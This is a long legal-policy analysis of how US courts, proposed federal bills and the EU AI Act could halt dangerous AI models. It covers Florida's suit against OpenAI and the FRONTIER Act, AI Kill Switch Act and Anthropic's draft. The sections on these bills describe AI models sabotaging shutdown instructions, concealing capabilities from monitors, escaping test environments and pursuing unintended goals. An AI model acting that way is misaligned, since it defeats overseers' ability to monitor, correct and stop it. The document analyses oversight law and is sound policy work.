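American courts treat an injunction before trial as an exceptional remedy, because it restrains a defendant that has not yet lost. A court document from another federal case, on Docket Alarm (2025), gives the federal test. The party that wants the order must clearly show that

1. it is likely to win the case
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order
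3. the balance of hardship between the two sides favours it
4. the order would be in the public interest.

Florida courts ordinarily apply a similar test, but Uthmeier argues for a lighter one. According to Tom's Hardware, he says the consumer-protection statute requires him to show only a "clear legal right" to relief, which he can do by showing that he is likely to win. The rationale for such a rule is that legislators have already decided that deceptive trade harms the public, so the state need not prove that harm in each case.

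Even under the lighter test, Florida's allegations don't fully support the halt it wants. If the judge finds that OpenAI misled parents about whether ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, an order to correct the advertising or keep minors off the service would directly address that wrong. A ban on training new models would not, because OpenAI has not yet deceived any Florida parent about an unreleased model. The nuisance and product claims offer more support for a ban, since Florida alleges that OpenAI dissolved safety teams and ignored its own scientists, which could affect the next model too. Uthmeier would still need evidence linking those failings to a particular future harm. The statements by Christiano and Altman help him show danger, but not that training a model breaks any Florida law.

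Judges are more comfortable with narrower requests than Florida's. *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes *Doe v. OpenAI*, in which a woman asked for an emergency order to cut off one user, an ex-boyfriend who she said had used ChatGPT to stalk her. The judge could identify who was said to be at risk and what OpenAI was being asked to do. Florida's request would require a judge to decide what counts as an adequate guardrail for a frontier model and who is independent enough to approve one.

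### Why a court is slower than an agency

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter restricting Anthropic's models took effect at once, and the company would have had to persuade a court to lift the restrictions. Uthmeier, by contrast, has to persuade a judge before he can restrict OpenAI.

The early stages of the suit took most of the summer. OpenAI moved it to federal court, where Florida called the company's arguments "frivolous" and accused it of trying to cause delay, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). In September, US District Judge Aileen Cannon sent the case back to state court. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that she found no federal jurisdiction over the state's consumer claims, even though some of them refer to a federal law on children's privacy. She also rejected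 "complete preemption", the idea that federal law governs a subject so fully that a state claim counts as a federal one. OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides parts of the case.

That decision, the latest reported ruling, settled only which court would hear the suit. In late October, almost five months after Florida sued, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* described the request for an injunction but mentioned no decision on it.

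Courts can move faster in an emergency. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing the other side, but the standard is high. Vermont's rule, which the Vermont Judiciary quotes in a case about AI software updates, requires sworn, specific facts that clearly show immediate and irreparable injury. It would be hard to meet that standard with a general warning about loss of control. State attorneys general can also subpoena information without first winning a case, which can produce evidence quickly but can't stop a training run. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face hack, according to his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

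The delay benefits both the company and the public. Florida had to set out its allegations in a public complaint, OpenAI can contest the evidence before the judge decides, and either side can appeal. Anthropic had none of these safeguards before it switched off Fable 5.

### Reaching a company in another state

OpenAI's main entities are headquartered in San Francisco and Altman lives in California, so a Florida court needs authority over them before it can order them to do anything. Uthmeier relies on Florida's long-arm statute, which lets the state's courts hear certain claims against outsiders who do business or cause harm there. He alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida and earns OpenAI millions of dollars a year there.

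That should be enough for a court in Florida to hear much of the case. The Constitution requires a link between the defendant, the state and the claim. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the US Supreme Court let people sue Ford in the states where they were injured because Ford had cultivated a market there for the car models involved. OpenAI has similarly cultivated a market for ChatGPT in Florida. The link is weaker for Altman. He can argue that running a company from California does not make him answerable in every state where it has customers, but Florida alleges that he personally approved the conduct at issue.

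Even if a court has authority over OpenAI, its order may not bind the company outside Florida. Tom's Hardware notes that the provision Uthmeier cites makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", and doubts that it would have force outside the state. If an injunction applies only in Florida, the broadest request could achieve very little, because OpenAI can train its models elsewhere. A judge could instead bar the company from offering new models in Florida until a third party had approved them. That order would be easier to defend and enforce, but OpenAI could respond by withholding the models from Florida and releasing them everywhere else.

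American courts sometimes order a company under their jurisdiction to change what it does in another state, and can fine it for contempt if it refuses. Such an order here would face an objection under the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule courts have inferred from Congress's constitutional power to regulate commerce among the states. It bars states from discriminating against businesses from other states or burdening interstate trade far more than the local benefit justifies.

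The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, and most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. The Supreme Court let the law stand and refused to adopt a rule against every state law with large effects outside the state. SB 53 looks fairly safe under that decision because it treats Californian and outside developers alike, and because publishing a safety framework costs little compared with training a frontier model.

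A Florida ban on development would be more vulnerable. California regulated pork sold in California, whereas Florida would be regulating work done legally in other states. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), a case about punitive damages, the Supreme Court said that a state may not punish a company in order to change its lawful conduct elsewhere. Uthmeier could reply that product-liability verdicts have always affected designs nationwide, and that a model trained in Texas can harm someone in Miami. That is a fair point about effects, but it would still be unusual for one county's court to supervise a company's research across the country.

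### Executive Order 14365 and the dispute over pre-emption

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to reduce state regulation of AI. He called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the Hindustan Times. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the order's two main tools: a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the loss of some federal broadband money for states whose laws the administration considers "onerous". The order names interference with interstate commerce as one possible ground for the court challenges.

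The order doesn't cancel SB 53 or any other state law. Pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law, must come from a statute, a valid federal regulation or the Constitution. The task force has to win in court, and states can also contest the funding condition. The president also asked for a legislative proposal, but said it should not pre-empt state child-safety laws. Florida's claims about minors therefore fit the administration's policy better than Florida's request to halt new models does.

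Congress has so far declined to displace state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. Since then, the debate has been about whether a federal law should be a floor or a ceiling for state laws. If Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, a floor would still let a state demand a report within 24 hours, but California could no longer allow 15 days. Under a ceiling, no state could require anything stricter than the federal rule.

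Technology companies want a federal ceiling on state AI rules, mainly because of cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The democratic argument for a ceiling is that if the largest state sets a rule that national companies follow everywhere, people in the other 49 states have had no vote on it.

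Those who want federal law to set only a minimum standard reply that states have acted while Congress has not, and that a weak federal law that blocked stricter state rules could leave the public with less protection than it has now. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to prohibit pre-emption and to let state officials enforce any federal rules.

The industry's complaint that state laws conflict is weaker for frontier models than the number of bills suggests. A developer can meet both California's and New York's deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent. Florida's suit is better evidence for the industry's view, because it could subject one company to a restriction that no legislature has adopted.

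After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, the politics moved towards a federal minimum standard that states could exceed. WilmerHale considers broad pre-emption of state laws unlikely in the new Congress. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, originally included a clause that would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in several areas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that a new version would displace only less stringent state laws.

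Even a federal ceiling on state AI rules might not end suits like Florida's. Laws against deception, negligence and public nuisance predate AI and apply to every business, and Congress often leaves such laws in place when it sets national standards for a product. To protect developers from these suits, Congress would probably have to say so in the statute.

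## Bills in Congress for a power to stop a model

No US statute expressly lets a federal official stop a company from developing or releasing a dangerous AI model. The June export-control order, which gave Anthropic no hearing, strengthened demands for an express power with rules on evidence, time limits and appeals. Three proposals would create such a power. Depending on the proposal, the Commerce Secretary, the Homeland Security Secretary or a federal judge would make the decision.

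### Three proposals and their dates

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, with Representative Lori Trahan as co-author. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Some commentators date the bill to June because the two members released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June and later split it into separate bills, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

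Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July too, according to the official record, although an early copy is dated 13 July.

Nobody has introduced the third proposal. Anthropic circulated it confidentially to a few congressional offices, and Politico obtained a copy and reported on it on 16 October. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises its main terms.

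The FRONTIER Act may also change, though the July text remains the official one. In November Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would weaken the bill's pre-emption of state law, require more incident reports, and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, where AI does most of the work of building the next models. Lau and colleagues relay this account, which mentions no change to the emergency power.

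| | FRONTIER Act, July text | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, through the director of CISA | Federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Covered models | Over 10^26 training operations | Over $100 million of computing power, from a company earning at least $500 million a year from the technology | Frontier models; press summaries give no threshold |
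| Trigger | Present or impending risk of mass harm | An incident that has already happened outside testing | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass harm |
| Proof | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | The Secretary's determination that an incident occurred | Whatever the judge requires |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No limit | Press summaries give none |
| Appeal | Hearing at Commerce, then a federal court | Petition to the Secretary; federal appeals court | A judge rules before any suspension |
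| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day; 10 years in prison if wilful | $20 million a day | Press summaries give none |
| Internal use | Covered | Unclear | Apparently covered |
| Open weights | Can stop publication, but not unconnected people who already have copies | Aimed mainly at hosted services | Press summaries do not address them |

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

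The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order and then a final one. The provisional order would require only a preliminary determination that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger is too close. A final order would require a written finding with facts and reasons.

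If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, it takes effect at once. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and Commerce then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If the developer applies on the last day, the decision is due by 10 April. The provisional order lapses on 15 April unless the Secretary has issued a final order by then. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding about the facts at that time.

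At the hearing, Commerce must show the developer the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define this phrase, so it is unclear whether the danger must be more likely than not. The Secretary chooses the hearing officer.

No court can examine the evidence until there is a final order. Before that, judges can hear only claims that the power itself is unconstitutional. Afterwards, the federal district court in Washington can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. That test is deferential, but it allows more review than Anthropic could have sought under export-control law. A developer can also apply to have an order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days.

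Much of the evidence would come from private assessors licensed by Commerce. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. Assessors would ordinarily judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a model could fail that test without posing an imminent catastrophic risk. An assessor who did find an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

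The emergency power covers any developer above the computing threshold, regardless of revenue. The Commerce Department may raise the threshold but not lower it, so an unusually dangerous model below the threshold would not be covered.

An order can restrict development, release or internal use, in whole or in part. It also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. An unconnected company that had already downloaded the weights could keep running them. Commerce could not simply issue a separate order to that company, because a company that only runs a model is not a "frontier developer".

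*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that the government could learn of incidents it has no power to act on. A developer must report within 72 hours that it has lost control of a model, even if nobody was hurt, but the Secretary can act only if there is also a risk of mass harm. The commentary slightly overstates the problem when it says the government could "only act on large events", since the Secretary may issue an order before any event. But Commerce could still learn that a model had escaped a test environment and lack the power to suspend it.

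The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This probably would not have prevented the order against Anthropic, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick's stated reason was the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and he could have argued that this was a different ground. Anthropic could have replied that the real concern was the model's hacking ability. A judge would have had to decide whether catastrophic risk was a "substantial part" of the reason for the order.

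### A shutdown order after an incident

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give CISA 90 days from enactment to issue a rule requiring companies to maintain the means to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely.

The Secretary could order a company to use these controls only after a "covered incident". There are four kinds:

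- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

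Only the second kind requires any damage. This trigger is narrower than the one in the FRONTIER Act because a forecast of mass death does not meet it, and broader because a harmless act of concealment does. The Secretary's response must be proportionate, so a small deception should not normally lead to a complete shutdown.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the petition fails. The company has 60 days from the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington. Orders under the bill do not expire, so an hour-long incident could lead to an indefinite suspension.

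It is unclear whether the bill covers a model used only inside the company that built it. The bill covers a company only if it offers "such technology" to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If these words refer to each model separately, an unreleased model is exempt, and so is every new model in the year of its launch, because it earned nothing the year before. That would defeat much of the bill's purpose, so a court might instead read the bill to cover all of a company's most expensive models once the company as a whole qualifies. CISA could try to settle the question by rule, since the bill requires it to update the definitions.

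A shutdown capability makes little sense for open weights once people have their own copies. The bill may not cover a developer that only publishes weights, but it could cover a large cloud company that hosts the same model. DW notes that even for hosted models, the government would depend on private companies to cooperate. That is true of the technical controls, although the bill also provides for on-site inspections and large fines.

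### A court order at Commerce's request

Anthropic's draft bill would not let the Commerce Department stop a model by itself. Officials who thought a model posed an imminent risk would have to ask the district court in Washington to suspend it, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

The evidence would come from independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, who would assess the companies periodically and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Companies could pay the evaluators directly as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

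The casualty and damage thresholds are nearly the same as in the FRONTIER Act, but the harm must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also lists chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and extortion or theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic's draft bill explicitly bars any other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. A temporary restraining order could stop a model quickly, but officials would need evidence ready for a judge, and the model would stay available until the judge acted.

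### Forty deaths and $800 million in damage

Suppose independent testers examine a model that its developer uses internally and plans to release next week. They judge that hackers would probably use it to attack a group of hospitals, killing 40 people and causing $800 million in damage.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An incident that caused 40 deaths and $800 million in property damage would not meet it, because the government cannot combine the two figures. It also cannot add together the victims of separate attacks.

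But the definition counts deaths and serious injuries together, so an attack that killed 40 people and seriously injured 11 would meet the threshold, with a total of 51. An attack that killed 40 hospital patients would very likely seriously injure at least 11 other people. The testers did not estimate injuries, and that omission could determine whether the attack is found to meet the threshold.

The bill's test is whether there is a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm above the threshold, even if that much harm is not the most likely result. It doesn't specify how probable the harm must be. If testers expected 40 deaths but saw a one-in-five chance of 60, the Secretary could call that risk material, and the developer could answer that the central estimate should count.

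The definition is also unclear about cases where other AI models could give the hackers the same help. One part covers assistance with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available", which suggests that a rival's public model would be a defence. But another part excludes publicly accessible information only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic used the comparison with other models in its dispute over Fable 5, and it is unclear how much that argument would count under this bill.

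Under the **AI Kill Switch Act**, the Secretary could not act on the forecast, because no incident has occurred. If the attack took place, its 40 deaths would be well above the minimum of 10. But it might still not qualify, because the deaths must result from conduct "unintended by a developer or operator", and the hackers operating the model would have intended them. A lawyer for the government would argue that the conduct need only be unintended by the developer.

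The result would change if the model had hidden its hacking ability from the developer's monitors during internal use. Concealment outside testing is a covered incident, so the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt, provided the Act covers unreleased models.

**Anthropic's draft** would probably give the same answer as the FRONTIER Act on the bare figures, and 11 serious injuries would probably change that answer in the same way. Commerce would then have to persuade a judge that the risk was imminent as well as foreseeable, which would be easier if the model were due for release next week than if it had no release date.

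The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft differ on whether the government could use its other powers when the harm is below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act rules out other federal powers only when officials act on a risk that meets its definition. Officials worried about 40 deaths might therefore still try an export-control order, with fewer protections for the developer than a more serious risk would require. Anthropic's draft, as CNA reports it, would stop other agencies from suspending the model at all.

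### Constitutional limits

An express statute would remove one weakness of the June order, its reliance on a law about exports. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling shows how closely judges read an old law when the government uses it in a new way. The FRONTIER Act names the power to suspend a model and the stages at which it applies, so a court would not have to infer that power from export law. The AI Kill Switch Act is more open to legal challenge where it relies on CISA to redefine the companies and models it covers, because a court could reject a rule that went beyond the statute.

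The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, raises a harder problem. American courts are most suspicious of a **prior restraint**, an order that stops speech before it happens. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed this would harm national security. A developer could argue that a model's code, weights or answers are speech, so an order against release is a prior restraint.

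If a judge agreed, procedure would matter. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove its case there. Any restraint before that had to be brief. Anthropic's draft fits this rule best because the government must go to a judge first. The FRONTIER Act does nearly the reverse, because the developer has to sue and cannot get ordinary judicial review for up to 45 days.

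The main reply is that stopping a dangerous function is different from stopping speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The order targeted what the program did when run, not the ideas it expressed. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit scheme does not need the *Freedman* procedures if it does not depend on what a speaker wants to say.

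This reply works well for some of the dangers in the FRONTIER Act and less well for others. If a model breaks into a hospital network on its own, that is an action, and the government can forbid it regardless of what the model says. Instructions for building a biological weapon are information, which is much closer to protected speech. The government would still have a very strong interest in preventing mass death, but it would need to show that a narrower measure would not work. The Act helps meet that requirement by letting the Secretary restrict particular uses or users instead of the whole model.

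The Constitution also guarantees due process, which normally requires notice and a hearing before the government takes away something valuable. Emergencies are an exception. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let officials close a mine at once if it endangered the public. The owner could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

That case supports allowing immediate orders against AI models. It gives less support to the FRONTIER Act's timetable, under which a decision after a hearing could take 40 days, though the 14-day limit for deciding requests to lift an order partly makes up for this. The AI Kill Switch Act is faster but protects the company less, since the Secretary can reject its petition by not responding. A court would probably ask how quickly someone other than the original decision-maker reviews the evidence.

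### Criticism of Anthropic's draft

Safety advocates criticized the draft as too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that it offered stronger transparency but weaker enforcement than the FRONTIER Act, in return for overriding more state law. He inferred that Anthropic was more afraid of enforcement against itself than of a government unable to enforce rules against anyone. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the draft could make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is under current law.

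Calvin's point is plausible because the draft would bar agencies other than Commerce from acting. Commerce can now at least attempt what it did in June, but under the draft it would have to wait for a judge.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, took a more favourable view. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic credit for proposing more than other leading developers had. He agreed that its rulemaking and shutdown powers were weaker than those in the FRONTIER Act, but thought this might be because a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse such powers. This was a practical concern for Anthropic, which had already lost two models to a government order that year. Bullock also preferred the draft's provisions on continuous auditing and on auditors' access to information, though he thought the access rules might still violate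 the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft did not contain everything the company wanted in law. He also said Anthropic would revise the pre-emption language, partly to leave states more room to set standards for evaluators and to regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. According to Lau and colleagues, he said the company would reconsider the risk thresholds too.

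Cimino said the aim was to let a court block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment. This test is better than a casualty forecast in one respect, because evaluators can measure what a model does and try to defeat its safeguards, but can only guess how many people a future attack would kill. This test might also cover the hospital example. Mowshowitz objected that a bill a company circulates is the company's request, and that this one started from too weak a position.

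The draft is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic said in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* quotes the company as opposing pre-emption unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework it was then proposing. Anthropic says the draft puts that framework into legislative language, but critics say the result is weaker.

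### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. They want to prohibit a whole class of AI systems instead of judging models one at a time. The Washington Examiner reported that Sanders introduced the bill that day, but the announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the legislation "forthcoming".

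*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban the development and deployment of both kinds. It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place.

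Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means dissolution.

In the hospital example, the ban would depend on whether the model was superintelligent or the company had built it during the pause, not on whether the attack killed 40 people or 60. The government would not have to forecast casualties, but much would depend on the definition of superintelligence. "Match" is a lower standard than most people associate with superintelligence, and a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about what counts as a broad range of tasks. Only the pause or the new agency's rules would cover a model that was very good at hacking but mediocre at everything else.

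A permanent ban would face a broader constitutional challenge than a 45-day order, since it would stop research before anyone had identified a particular danger. Its supporters could answer that it would be too late to act once a dangerous system existed. According to the summary, the agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which would be difficult if the weights had already spread.

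### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026, but President Trump remains in office. Bills that the present Congress has not passed expire in early January, and members would have to reintroduce them. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote, according to Saxena. Trahan was still rewriting the bill at the end of November.

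The new majority can hold hearings and pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, the bill would normally need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. He has preferred voluntary commitments, so a mandatory power to stop models probably needs his consent or has to be part of a larger bill that he wants to sign.

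Some Republicans are interested. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has a Republican among its three co-chairs and, by Lau and colleagues' count, more than two dozen members. In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz came close to proposing a bill on advanced AI with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill* relays a Punchbowl report, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. Anthropic reportedly wanted companies to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions.

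Democrats also have to decide how much power to give this administration. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders. House Democrats are already investigating whether Secretary Lutnick's family links to Nvidia influenced his decisions on chip exports. Democrats could require a judge to approve the orders, as Anthropic proposes, or let the Secretary issue them and have a court review the evidence within days.

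## The EU AI Act's powers over foreign model providers

The European Union already has many of the powers that the bills in Congress would create. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose AI model, test the model, call for its withdrawal and fine the company. These powers come from the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, and the Commission exercises them mostly through its AI Office. The EU has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems until at least December 2027, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, but the powers over models took effect on schedule.

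Most leading developers are American or Chinese. The Act applies to them if they offer their models in the EU, wherever their offices and servers are. It does not require them to get the Commission's approval first.

### How a foreign company comes under the Act

Article 2 of the Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not the provider is based in the Union. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, an annotated copy of the text, defines placing a model on the market as making it available there for the first time, for payment or free of charge. An American company that sells access to a customer in Lyon has done this, and a Chinese company that publishes its model's weights for European businesses to download probably has too.

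A developer can also place a model on the market by building it into its own product. According to the European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer that offers its model only through a chatbot normally has a model provider's duties for that model.

A separate clause covers foreign AI systems, meaning finished products such as hiring tools, whose output people use in the EU. It does not cover the models inside them. Without that distinction, the Act could apply to almost any model in the world once someone in the EU read one of its answers.

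A foreign provider must appoint a representative in the EU by written mandate before entering the market there, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The representative checks that the technical documents exist and keeps a copy for the authorities for ten years. Under Article 54(4) and (5), the AI Office can deal with the representative instead of the provider. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why.

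The representative gives the Commission a contact in Europe and possibly an early warning, but nothing to seize. It can be a law firm or a compliance company that holds none of the developer's money, and the article on fines applies only to the provider.

### Systemic-risk models and their extra duties

The Act's safety duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant articles. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, one-tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

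The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its size, benchmark results and number of users. For example, it could designate a small model that was unusually good at hacking. The US FRONTIER Act would not allow such designations.

*Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model meets the threshold, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". A company that schedules a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations knows before the run begins that the model will meet the threshold. On a natural reading, the two weeks start when the company knows this, so the Commission could learn about a model months before its release. But a company that has not decided whether to sell the model in Europe could argue that it is not yet a provider under the Act.

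A provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. It has to prove this, and the model stays in the systemic-risk category if the Commission is not persuaded. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

Every model provider has duties covering documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four more for providers of systemic-risk models. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, they must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and mitigate the risks the models could pose at EU level. Article 55(1)(c) and (d) also require them to report serious incidents "without undue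 delay" and to protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

None of these duties requires a provider to get anyone's consent before releasing a model. It can release the model the day after finishing its risk assessment. But the Commission can enforce the duty to mitigate risks. Releasing a plainly dangerous model with plainly inadequate safeguards may itself break Article 55, whereas it would not by itself break California's law.

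### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 leaves many details open, such as how thorough an evaluation must be and what counts as undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025, fills in many of them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is for providers of systemic-risk models.

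Signing the Code is voluntary. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories, and says that the Code neither replaces the law nor exempts anyone from it. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply, while non-signatories must show compliance some other way. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

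The Act and the Code's safety chapter together determine what the AI Office receives without having to ask for it.

| What the provider sends | Source of the duty | When |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model meets, or will meet, the computing threshold | Article 52 | Within two weeks |
| The company's safety and security framework | Code | Within five business days of the company confirming it |
| A report on the particular model, its risks and its safeguards | Code | By the time of release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
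| A first report on a serious incident | Article 55 and Code | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

The model report requirement is far from licensing, because the AI Office may receive the report on the day of the launch. If the AI Office thinks a signatory is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full version three weeks later. The delay may not matter much for a hosted model, but thousands of people could have downloaded an open-weight model before the AI Office gets the full report.

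### From an alert to a recall

If the AI Office becomes worried about a model, it can use powers that the Act lists in order of increasing severity.

| Step | Legal basis | Main condition | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Article 90 | The scientific panel suspects a concrete EU-level risk, or thinks a model belongs in the systemic-risk category | AI Office processes a complete alert within two weeks |
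| Request for information | Article 91 | The Commission needs documents or answers to assess compliance | Set in each request |
| Evaluation | Article 92 | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | Set in each decision |
| Request for measures | Article 93 | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | No overall limit |
| Fine | Article 101 | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently | At least 21 days to answer the findings |
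| Court review | Article 101 and the EU treaties | The provider sues | Two months to start the case |

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, and at least a simple majority of them, 31, must support an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). That is a demanding condition for a warning that may be urgent. But the AI Office can act without an alert. After an alert, it must either begin using its powers or close the file within two weeks, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025).

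A request for information must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fines, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue", in effect a formal conversation with the company, and may also hold one before an evaluation or a request for measures. The dialogue is optional for the Office, so a company cannot insist on one to gain time.

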